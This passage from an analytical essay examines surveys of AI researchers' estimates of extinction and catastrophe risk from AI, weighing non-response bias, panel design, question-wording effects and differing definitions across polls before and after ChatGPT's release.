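She also looks at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk, and their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't create the 5% median. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%.

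A small group can shift the mean more easily than the median. If the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest had averaged 40% on the extinction question, the mean without them would have been 13.5% instead of 16.2%. Even then, most of the average would come from the other respondents.

The preprint also reports a wider gap that can't be right. According to one table, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. The next table gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The percentages also conflict with the overall result that 38% gave at least 10%, because the two groups would account for nearly all of those people and almost none of the 970 or so other respondents could have answered that high. The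 medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction question don't have this problem and are safer to quote.

If the group sizes in the first of those tables are correct, about two in five respondents had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, so the sample may be more engaged than the figure of 10.3% suggests. ChatGPT could have enlarged this group, either by leading more researchers to think about AI risk or by making those who did more willing to respond. But this would probably have had a limited effect on the average. If the engaged group's mean differed from the other respondents' by ten points, its share of the sample would have to grow by 21 percentage points to produce the rise from 2023 to 2024.

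A self-selected group can give very different answers. At a Harvard event in 2026, the mean answer to a question adapted from the survey was 50.5%, almost three times the ESPAI mean of 18.3%. The audience had decided to attend, whereas ESPAI's organizers write to every author they can find at their chosen venues. The changed wording may also explain some of the difference, so the 50.5% can't serve as a later data point in the ESPAI series.

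A few such people could noticeably change a survey's mean. If one in twenty of the 2023 respondents had been replaced by someone from a group with a mean of 50.5%, the overall mean would have risen from 16.2% to 17.9%, most of the way to the 2024 figure.

### Asking the same people twice

A panel avoids most of these difficulties, because a change in one person's answers can't come from a change in the sample. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe was the first panel for forecasts of AI progress. It was part of the 2019 survey by Zhang's team.

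The main part of that survey went to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 (20%) responded. Most of the surveying took place between 16 September and 13 October 2019, but a technical error had left out some questions for part of the sample, so the team sent those people a corrected version in March 2020. The team then removed 214 people who hadn't answered the forecasting questions and 14 whose answers were unusable, leaving 296 for the analysis of timelines.

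These respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The team defined this as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That definition is easier to meet than ESPAI's HLMI. The 373 people who answered the outcome question included members of the panel. Their median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad".

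For the panel, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI round and kept the original definition of HLMI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. Among these 49, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. In the separate samples of 2016 and 2019, it moved only from 2058 to 2060.

The panel is too small to establish that individual researchers had become more cautious while more optimistic newcomers kept the average steady, since the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. The panel also didn't represent everyone who had answered in 2016. Only 14% of those who replied again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't.

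This panel ended about three years before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. In 2022, AI Impacts asked former participants their old questions again, which could allow individuals' answers to be compared up to a few months before the release. Grace and colleagues measure the change from 2022 to 2023 by comparing two separate samples.

Some people must have answered in both 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts might be able to identify them because it sent private links to known addresses. But very few will have seen the same direct question twice. If half of the 149 people who answered the extinction question in 2022 published at one of the six venues again, and 24% of those replied in 2023 (the rate in Zhang's panel), about 18 people answered both surveys, and only about nine of them would have received the extinction question again. Under the same assumptions,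 about 67 people would have answered the outcome question in both rounds.

A new panel would need to be much larger. If the standard deviation is 23 points and the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7, the change in the mean has a standard error of about 4.2 points for a panel of eighteen people. With all 149 people, it would be 1.5 points, somewhat lower than the 1.9 for the separate samples of 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts could still ask the 2022 respondents the same questions again. Comparing their answers would show whether they had changed their minds since before ChatGPT, but any change would also reflect everything that has happened since its release.

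### Researchers at the leading laboratories

People at the companies building the most advanced AI systems are hard to reach with a survey of published authors. Some never publish, and others leave the sampling frame when they stop publishing. Those who are invited may be less likely to reply, since people in industry were generally less likely to. The ESPAI results for "industry" combine them with researchers at many other companies.

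A large change of opinion at these companies would barely affect the ESPAI average. If 5% of respondents worked there and their mean estimate doubled from 20% to 40%, the overall mean would rise by one percentage point, which is too little for the comparison between 2022 and 2023 to have detected.

Interviews suggest that such researchers see some questions differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a leading AI company (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI) and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

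The interviews were about the automation of AI research, which could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones, until people are no longer needed. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than laboratory researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth.

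This divide concerns how fast AI might improve, and a researcher who expects explosive growth could still expect a good outcome. It therefore doesn't show that laboratory staff would give higher estimates on the extinction question. The participants were also far from a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. They recruited ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants.

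The interviews took place only once, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show when the divide appeared or whether it has grown. To find out, AI Impacts could separately report the answers from researchers at the leading companies in each round, if enough of them replied to give a meaningful average without revealing who they were.

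## Checking how much wording moves the answers

Similar people can give different estimates when survey questions describe much the same event in different words. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is only one of those routes. Yet in ESPAI, the mean estimate was higher on the loss-of-control question than on the extinction question in both 2022 (20.5% against 15.7%) and 2023 (19.4% against 16.2%).

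### A narrower event with a higher estimate

In 2023, the mean answers to the two wordings differed by 3.2 points. The standard errors of the two means are 0.63 and 1.01 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 1.01²) = 1.19 points. If wording had no effect on the mean answer, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

| Comparison of means | Difference | 95% interval |
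|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control minus extinction, 2022 | +4.8 points | −0.6 to +10.2 |
| Loss-of-control minus extinction, 2023 | +3.2 points | +0.9 to +5.5 |
| Extinction question, 2022 to 2023 | +0.5 points | −3.3 to +4.3 |
| Loss-of-control question, 2022 to 2023 | −1.1 points | −5.6 to +3.4 |

Changing a few words made more difference to the mean than the fourteen months around ChatGPT's release.

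The true effect of the wording is probably larger than 3.2 points, because consistent answers would have had a lower mean on the loss-of-control question than on the extinction question. If respondents thought that three-quarters of the extinction risk came from loss of control, for example, that mean should have been about 12%, and the wording would have added seven points. The medians, 10% for loss of control and 5% for extinction, exaggerate the gap, because the shares of respondents giving at least 10% were close, at 51% and 47%.

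The 2022 gap between answers to the two questions could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. Chance doesn't explain the 2023 gap, and because the questions were randomly assigned, they are unlikely to have gone to different kinds of people.

The named cause may have made the event easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this effect in 1983 with a question about floods. People gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than a thousand people than to such a flood anywhere in North America. Similarly, the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" suggests how a catastrophe could happen, while respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of a way themselves.

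Some respondents may also have understood the questions differently from how AI Impacts meant them. A person could take "AI advances causing" extinction to mean that technical progress itself causes it, and leave out a disaster in which people fail to supervise a system they already have. Or they could assume that people will be unable to control AI and estimate only the chance that this causes extinction. Someone who sees a 40% chance of losing control, and a 40% chance that this would then cause extinction, should answer 16%, but on that reading would answer 40%. If one respondent in ten made this mistake and answered 32 points too high, the mean would rise by 3.2 points.

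AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking the same people both questions. It could then ask those who still gave loss of control the higher probability what they had in mind.

The inconsistency also weakens an argument in AI Impacts' FAQ. Some respondents put the risk at 5% or more without a time limit, others within a century, and others from a specific cause. AI Impacts infers that the group as a whole must put the general risk at 5% or more. By the same logic, the median of 10% on the loss-of-control question would imply a median of at least 10% on the extinction question, but the median there was 5%. The claim of at least 5% is still correct, because it follows from the extinction question alone.

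### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

The difference between the two questions was even larger in 2023, when the figure was 9% for the outcome question and 16.2% for the extinction question. The outcome figure should have been the higher one, because that question assumes HLMI and covers more kinds of disaster.

The question's five-outcome format may have kept the answers down. People who are unsure how to divide 100% among several categories tend to start from equal shares and adjust, usually by too little. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. The equal share is 20% with five outcomes, but 50% for a single event that either happens or doesn't.

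Suppose a respondent's considered estimate of catastrophe is 5%, but the answer is a blend of three parts considered estimate and one part equal share:

- With five outcomes: 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75%
- With one event: 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 50 = 16.25%

These are almost exactly the two means from 2023. The match is weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers can be made to fit any two results, but the same blend can be tested on the 2022 survey. The mean for "extremely bad" that year was 14%. Under the blend, this implies a considered estimate of 12% and a mean of 21.5% on the extinction question. The actual mean was 15.7%, more than three standard errors lower. Partition dependence of a fixed strength therefore can't account for both surveys' results.

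The choice of categories also affects the answers. If AI Impacts split "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes", the two together would probably receive more probability than the single category does now. The median answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Three of the five are within five points of an equal share, 20%. People who started at 20% for each category and adjusted would probably give answers like these, although the respondents may simply have believed those numbers.

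Comparing the two formats also doesn't show what respondents mean by "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close and suggest that most of the probability may be for extinction or similar disempowerment. AI Impacts has since been more cautious, and its FAQ lists uncertainty about which outcomes respondents imagine as one of the survey's main limitations. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than literal extinction. The word "extinction" may also bring to mind different causes than "disempowerment", so a headline that omits "disempowerment" can mislead people about both the kind of danger and its size.

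### The 100-year limit

Adding a deadline can only lower the probability of an event, and the answers were lower with one. In 2023, the mean answer to the 100-year question was 14.4%, 1.8 points below the mean for the extinction question, which had no deadline (95% interval for the difference −0.3 to 3.9). The difference is clearer in the share of respondents who answered at least 10%, which was 41% for the 100-year question and 47% for the extinction question.

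Taken at face value, the means imply that 89% of all the risk from AI falls within the next hundred years. That would make sense to someone who expects HLMI by 2047 and thinks the first decades afterwards are the most dangerous. It fits less well with the same survey's forecast of only a 50% chance that all occupations will be automated by 2116. Many respondents may have paid little attention to the deadline and answered as they would have without it. If so, the 100-year question is a poor measure of how soon researchers expect a catastrophe.

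### Showing people the odds of rare events

Ezra Karger and colleagues reported a much larger effect of wording in 2023, from an experiment that accompanied a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament.

Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates to estimate, as percentages, the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and the probability that AI would be the cause. In a follow-up survey, the team showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities written as odds. These included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning during one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

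| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The typical participant now considered extinction from AI a third as likely as a random baby becoming president.

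The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Asking for a percentage may lead people to answer between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths suggests that the right answer is tiny. One could separate the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

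The result shows that many of the graduates had no settled estimate to report. The low answers aren't necessarily better, because people who have just read about lightning may be comparing extinction with rare accidents instead of thinking about AI.

Whether AI researchers would react the same way is unknown. Grace and colleagues think they might to some degree, but that expertise and quantitative training could reduce the effect. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, made a similar guess about the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views on the subject. But even if the examples reduced researchers' estimates only a thousandfold, rather than a millionfold, 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

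AI Impacts gives several reasons in its FAQ to doubt that respondents who answered 5% had a tiny probability in mind. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if all those answers were also failed attempts to express tiny numbers. Respondents who had already thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave slightly higher estimates than the rest, although they have presumably had more chances to compare the risk with other rare events.

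The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the graduates did what it assumes is unlikely. Their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. They weren't rounding up a tiny number, but they gave up the 5% easily. The higher estimates from people who had thought more about the subject are better evidence, though some of them may have thought about it because they were already worried.

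If the examples pushed a random half of the 2023 ESPAI answers to the extinction question close to zero, the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 8%, and the median would be close to zero. AI Impacts could test for this effect by showing the examples to a random group of respondents in the next round.

### Two ways of asking about dates

AI researchers' answers about timing also depend on wording. In 2023, respondents who were asked when HLMI would reach given probabilities of arriving put the 50% mark 17 years away, while those asked how likely it was by given years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight in a combined forecast. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

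The shift between rounds is still visible, because even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference, though the two questions should have much the same answer. Grace (2022) announced that year's HLMI forecast in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased the forecast.

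| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap | Wait for occupations divided by wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap nearly halved in two years, but the wait for occupations was about four times as long as the wait for HLMI in every round. The wording therefore seems to multiply people's answers rather than add a fixed number of years.

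Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents consider four particular jobs and name one they expect to be among the last machines can do, which may draw their attention to the hardest cases. Some may also think of occupations as involving more physical work, or forget that the question is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

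Even specialists make that last mistake. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that full automation of labour in ESPAI requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the question includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Language models drafted most of the RAND text, though researchers checked and revised it. If researchers who study these forecasts can overlook the instruction, some people answering a 16-minute survey probably do too.

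Changing a question's wording doesn't always change the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents its old question about the priority of AI safety research and others a version with one more example, research on biases in AI models. The answers were so similar (p = .564) that Grace and colleagues combined them. Adding an example of familiar research apparently has little effect on a general attitude, whereas wording affects estimates of unfamiliar events and distant dates much more.

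### Objections to the extinction questions

Some AI researchers think that the questions encourage alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He liked some of them but thought that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects to having to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before they answer.

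Only the outcome question is open to the objection about assuming HLMI, and it produced the lowest estimate of catastrophe in 2023. The three direct questions don't assume HLMI, and their means were higher. A stronger criticism would be that naming extinction at all makes it seem more likely. This is plausible, because naming a cause appears to have raised estimates in the loss-of-control question. ESPAI can't measure the effect, because all four of its questions about catastrophe mention extinction. Respondents can at least answer 0%, as a quarter of them did on the outcome question in 2022.

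The article also notes that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a possible threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' work on AI, says people in the field increasingly question the movement's influence over the AI industry and regulation.

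Katja Grace replies that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. She adds in the FAQ that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and she says it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing bias and then introduce it for the funders' sake.

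This is a better answer to the charge that AI Impacts adjusts its results for money than to the concern about framing, because people who already consider extinction important may choose to ask about it without any pressure from a funder. The questions are public, so readers can judge them directly. The known problems, such as the undefined "disempowerment" and the higher estimates for loss of control, would exist no matter who had paid for the survey.

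Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says that the survey leaves out conferences on AI and ethics, and suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply. The comparison with non-respondents supports her suspicion, since widely cited researchers were less likely to take part. But seniority made little difference to answers about "extremely bad" outcomes.

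### When a framing effect cancels out

Dietterich's objection and the experiment with rare events both concern the level of the estimates. They matter less for change over time, because AI Impacts keeps its wording the same, and a constant framing effect, like a constant non-response bias, cancels out when one round is compared with another. If researchers' considered estimate rises from 10% to 12% and the wording adds six points each time, the survey result rises from 16% to 18%, the same two-point increase.

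ESPAI's fixed-year questions usually use horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, but an early mistake left the HLMI question with 40 instead of 50. Grace and colleagues kept the 40 in 2023 so that the answers would be comparable with earlier ones.

A framing effect that multiplies answers, as the difference between tasks and occupations seems to, only partly cancels out when surveys with the same wording are compared. If the wording makes every answer 1.6 times too high, a rise from 10% to 12% appears as a rise from 16% to 19.2%. This exaggerates the change in percentage points but preserves its direction and its proportional size, one-fifth.

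The comparison is misleading if the effect of the wording changes between surveys. If the wording added six points in 2022 and four in 2023, the result would be 16% in both years, hiding the rise from 10% to 12%. ChatGPT could have caused such a change. A researcher may have taken "future advanced AI systems" to mean a distant and hypothetical machine in summer 2022, and a more capable chatbot in autumn 2023. That researcher could give a lower estimate without being any less worried about the distant machine. The public letters could have raised estimates by making extinction from AI a more familiar idea.

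Comparing differently worded questions partly tests whether the effects of wording stayed constant. If they did, the gap between the answers to two questions should stay about the same unless opinion changed on only one of them. The gap between the loss-of-control and extinction questions fell from 4.8 points in 2022 to 3.2 in 2023. That 1.6-point fall is well within chance, given a standard error of 3.0 points, but a test this imprecise would also miss a fairly large change.

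The gap between answers to the extinction and outcome questions grew from 1.7 to 7.2 points. Even assuming the widest possible spread of answers to the outcome question, the 95% interval for that growth is about 0.6 to 10.4 points, so a constant framing effect alone can't explain it. Answers to the two direct questions show no such change, but the meaning of both questions could have shifted together, because neither defines "AI advances" or "advanced AI systems" the way the survey defines HLMI.

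AI Impacts already uses a method that could detect such a shift. When developing questions, it asks test respondents to think aloud about what the words mean and how they reach their answers. If it repeated those interviews with the old questions in every round, it could see whether researchers had begun to imagine different machines when reading the same words.

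## Comparing other polls from before and after ChatGPT

ESPAI is one organisation's series, so its results would be more convincing if a second series showed the same pattern. But no well-known poll of AI specialists asked similar groups of people the same question about catastrophe both before and after 30 November 2022. Some polls asked about catastrophe in 2021 or 2022 and others between 2024 and 2026, but they asked different people about different events. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, the closest to ESPAI in method, came too early, and Field ran the 2025 survey of experts only once.

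### Polls taken before ChatGPT

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. The survey ran in May and June 2022, overlapping the start of that year's ESPAI round. The results cover 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

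Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly that it is plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The margin of error was five or six percentage points.

The 36% is a share of people, and "plausible" doesn't specify a probability. One researcher might call a 2% risk plausible, while another might use the word only for risks of 20% or more. The 36% therefore can't be compared with the 48% of ESPAI respondents who, that summer, gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance.

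The statement drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents thought the comparison to nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the training data, the design and the uses. A researcher who feared an AI catastrophe could have disagreed with the statement for that reason alone.

Women (46%) and underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree than the sample as a whole. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because AI already harms them disproportionately. But in ESPAI, women tended to give less extreme answers in both directions, so the two surveys may have measured different kinds of concern.

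Nobody appears to have repeated the NLP survey. A rerun of the same size would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about ten points. It would need a similar mix of respondents, which could be difficult because 37% of the original respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended about a month before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants included AI specialists, experts on other threats, and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They estimated the probability of human extinction and of catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period.

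*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as roughly 3%, which was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The two groups debated for months and could win money for persuasive arguments, but neither changed its estimate much.

If months of organised debate hardly changed anyone's forecast, it's less surprising that ESPAI's averages barely changed between 2022 and 2023. But the debaters had probably heard many of the arguments before, whereas ChatGPT was new to everyone outside OpenAI and so may have been more likely to change forecasts.

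The closest later figure is the 5% median on ESPAI's 100-year question in 2023. An increase from 3% to 5% would be proportionally large, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the ESPAI question also counts permanent disempowerment and its respondents were conference authors, not people recruited for a forecasting tournament. Some of the tournament's organisers later ran another debate about AI risk, but they chose participants for their opposing views, so its averages can't serve as a second measurement.

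People who work on AI safety gave much higher estimates. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a short survey to 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%. The question had no deadline and covered far more than extinction, since even a peaceful future would count if it fell far enough short of what was possible.

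Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 safety and governance researchers at around the same time. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of several ways it could have happened. Because these estimates assume a catastrophe, they don't measure how likely respondents thought one was.

A later poll, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, covers a similar community. The main problem with all such polls is selection bias, as a reader's comment on this one describes. People who think AGI is very far away have less reason to work on AI safety, and those who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". So a high average among safety researchers partly reflects who chooses to work in the field.

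The median in Bensinger's poll was ten times the median among the tournament's AI specialists, though the two polls were only about a year apart and both preceded ChatGPT. Because estimates differ this much between groups and definitions, a writer could find either a rise or a fall after ChatGPT by choosing which early poll to start from.

### Polls about AI's general impact

The Pew Research Center's 2025 report compares the views of the American public with those of 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew surveyed in 2024. Pew asked both groups how positive they felt about AI's effects and how governments should regulate it, not how likely a catastrophe was. Pew found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

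The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, asked about the same period in spring 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of its experts expected a positive effect, about the same share as in the Pew survey. Among the public, the share was 42%, compared with Pew's 17%. Public opinion is unlikely to have improved that much in two years, so the samples or the answer options probably differ enough to make the similarity between the expert results a coincidence.

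The institute's figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since summer 2025. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists for the first time to update their answers to an earlier question about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists rate the impact on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

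Altogether 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some participants changed their forecasts more than these means suggest, with 15% moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one level. Separate samples like ESPAI's would have shown only the small net rise.

The scale measures how much AI changes the world, for better or worse, so a panelist who expects extinction and one who expects the end of disease could both choose level 10. The same wave included a question about AGI, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't present that question as a repeat, and its published highlights include no estimate of catastrophe. Even if panelists are asked about catastrophe twice, their first answers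 will date from at least two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

### How a definition can produce a surge in alarm

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds held in September, October and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

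For each risk, the experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming sensible, affordable ones. Without additional measures, the mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%.

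These figures look alarming beside ESPAI's. Portfolio reports that researchers in December 2024 gave a mean of 18.3% for extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future. Less than a year later, the Delphi experts gave a mean of 21.5% for catastrophe by 2030. It would be careless to conclude from these two means that experts now expect within five years what they had recently thought might take centuries.

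The two studies use very different definitions of catastrophe. In the Delphi study, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population. Hurricane Katrina cost roughly $125 billion, so an equally expensive AI failure would qualify even if nobody died.

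Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after pilot tests because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. At $10 billion a year, a risk would do $50 billion of damage in five years without any disaster, half the $100 billion that the final definition requires.

The next table uses invented probabilities to show how one researcher could answer both surveys without changing her mind. The columns on the right show which results each definition includes.

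| Worst result of AI | Her probability | Delphi catastrophe by 2030 | Tournament catastrophe by 2030 | ESPAI extinction question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030: losses over $100 billion or similar intangible harm, under a million deaths | 14% | yes | no | no |
| By 2030: 1 million to 800 million deaths | 3.7% | yes | no | no |
| By 2030: more than 800 million deaths, but humanity recovers | 0.2% | yes | yes | no |
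| By 2030: extinction | 0.1% | yes | yes | yes |
| After 2030: extinction or permanent disempowerment | 4.9% | no | no | yes |
| **Her answer** | | **18%** | **0.3%** | **5%** |

If she had answered ESPAI in 2022 and the Delphi study in 2025, her estimate would seem to have more than tripled, but only because the definition changed. Her answer under the tournament's definition is also realistic, since Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

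Most ESPAI respondents are ordinary conference authors, while the Delphi study recruited people with experience in AI risk or governance, including some who nominated themselves. They rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so the number of people behind each mean ranges from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own specialities.

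The assumed policy made a large difference too. With affordable safety measures in place, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. ESPAI doesn't specify which policies respondents should assume, so some may expect strong regulation and others none.

The experts also didn't estimate the combined probability of the risks, and adding up the separate risks would be wrong because they overlap. A single AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could belong to several categories. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

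None of this rules out a real rise in concern during 2025. But the Delphi study can't show that concern rose, because it measured opinion in a single year and didn't ask separately about extinction.

Confusing the mean with the median can falsely suggest a sharp rise in estimates, even within ESPAI. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, reports 5% as the mean answer to the 2023 extinction question, but 5% was the median. Comparing that figure with the 2024 mean of 18.3% would suggest that estimates had more than tripled.

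### A media poll of 103 researchers

The news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, just after a month of public warnings from people at the leading laboratories. The poll is too small and too different from earlier surveys to give a first sign of how researchers responded to those warnings.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% gave at least 10% on the three direct questions together, which would suggest that concern had fallen. On the 100-year question alone, the share in 2023 was 41%, which would suggest no change. The Alliancy figure comes from 103 respondents, so its margin of error is more than nine percentage points either way, which is too wide to support either conclusion. These respondents may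 also have taken "catastrophe" to mean something much milder than extinction or disempowerment.

Other results are just as imprecise. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 39.2% of respondents wanted slower development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The combined 54.9% matches the "more than half" in Sandle's article, but its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the true share could be below half. Ten people made up the 9.7% who expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity.

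News sites headlined the poll differently. Sandle wrote that researchers "sound alarm" over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk, while Alliancy's headline was that they mainly fear how people will use AI. The answers give some support to both. Alliancy's article opens by reporting that nearly two-thirds found a major threat to humanity within five years plausible. But Playtech describes the question as being about an AI system capable of improving itself, and someone who thinks such a system is decades away could still agree that it would be dangerous.

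### When a 10% risk isn't someone's main worry

In summer 2024, about halfway between the last two ESPAI rounds, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk. In the ESPAI round a few months later, half of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL survey. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, including scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. Of these, 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The team thinks this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

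Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the researchers assigned each of the 3,718 answers to up to three categories. The most common category was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%.

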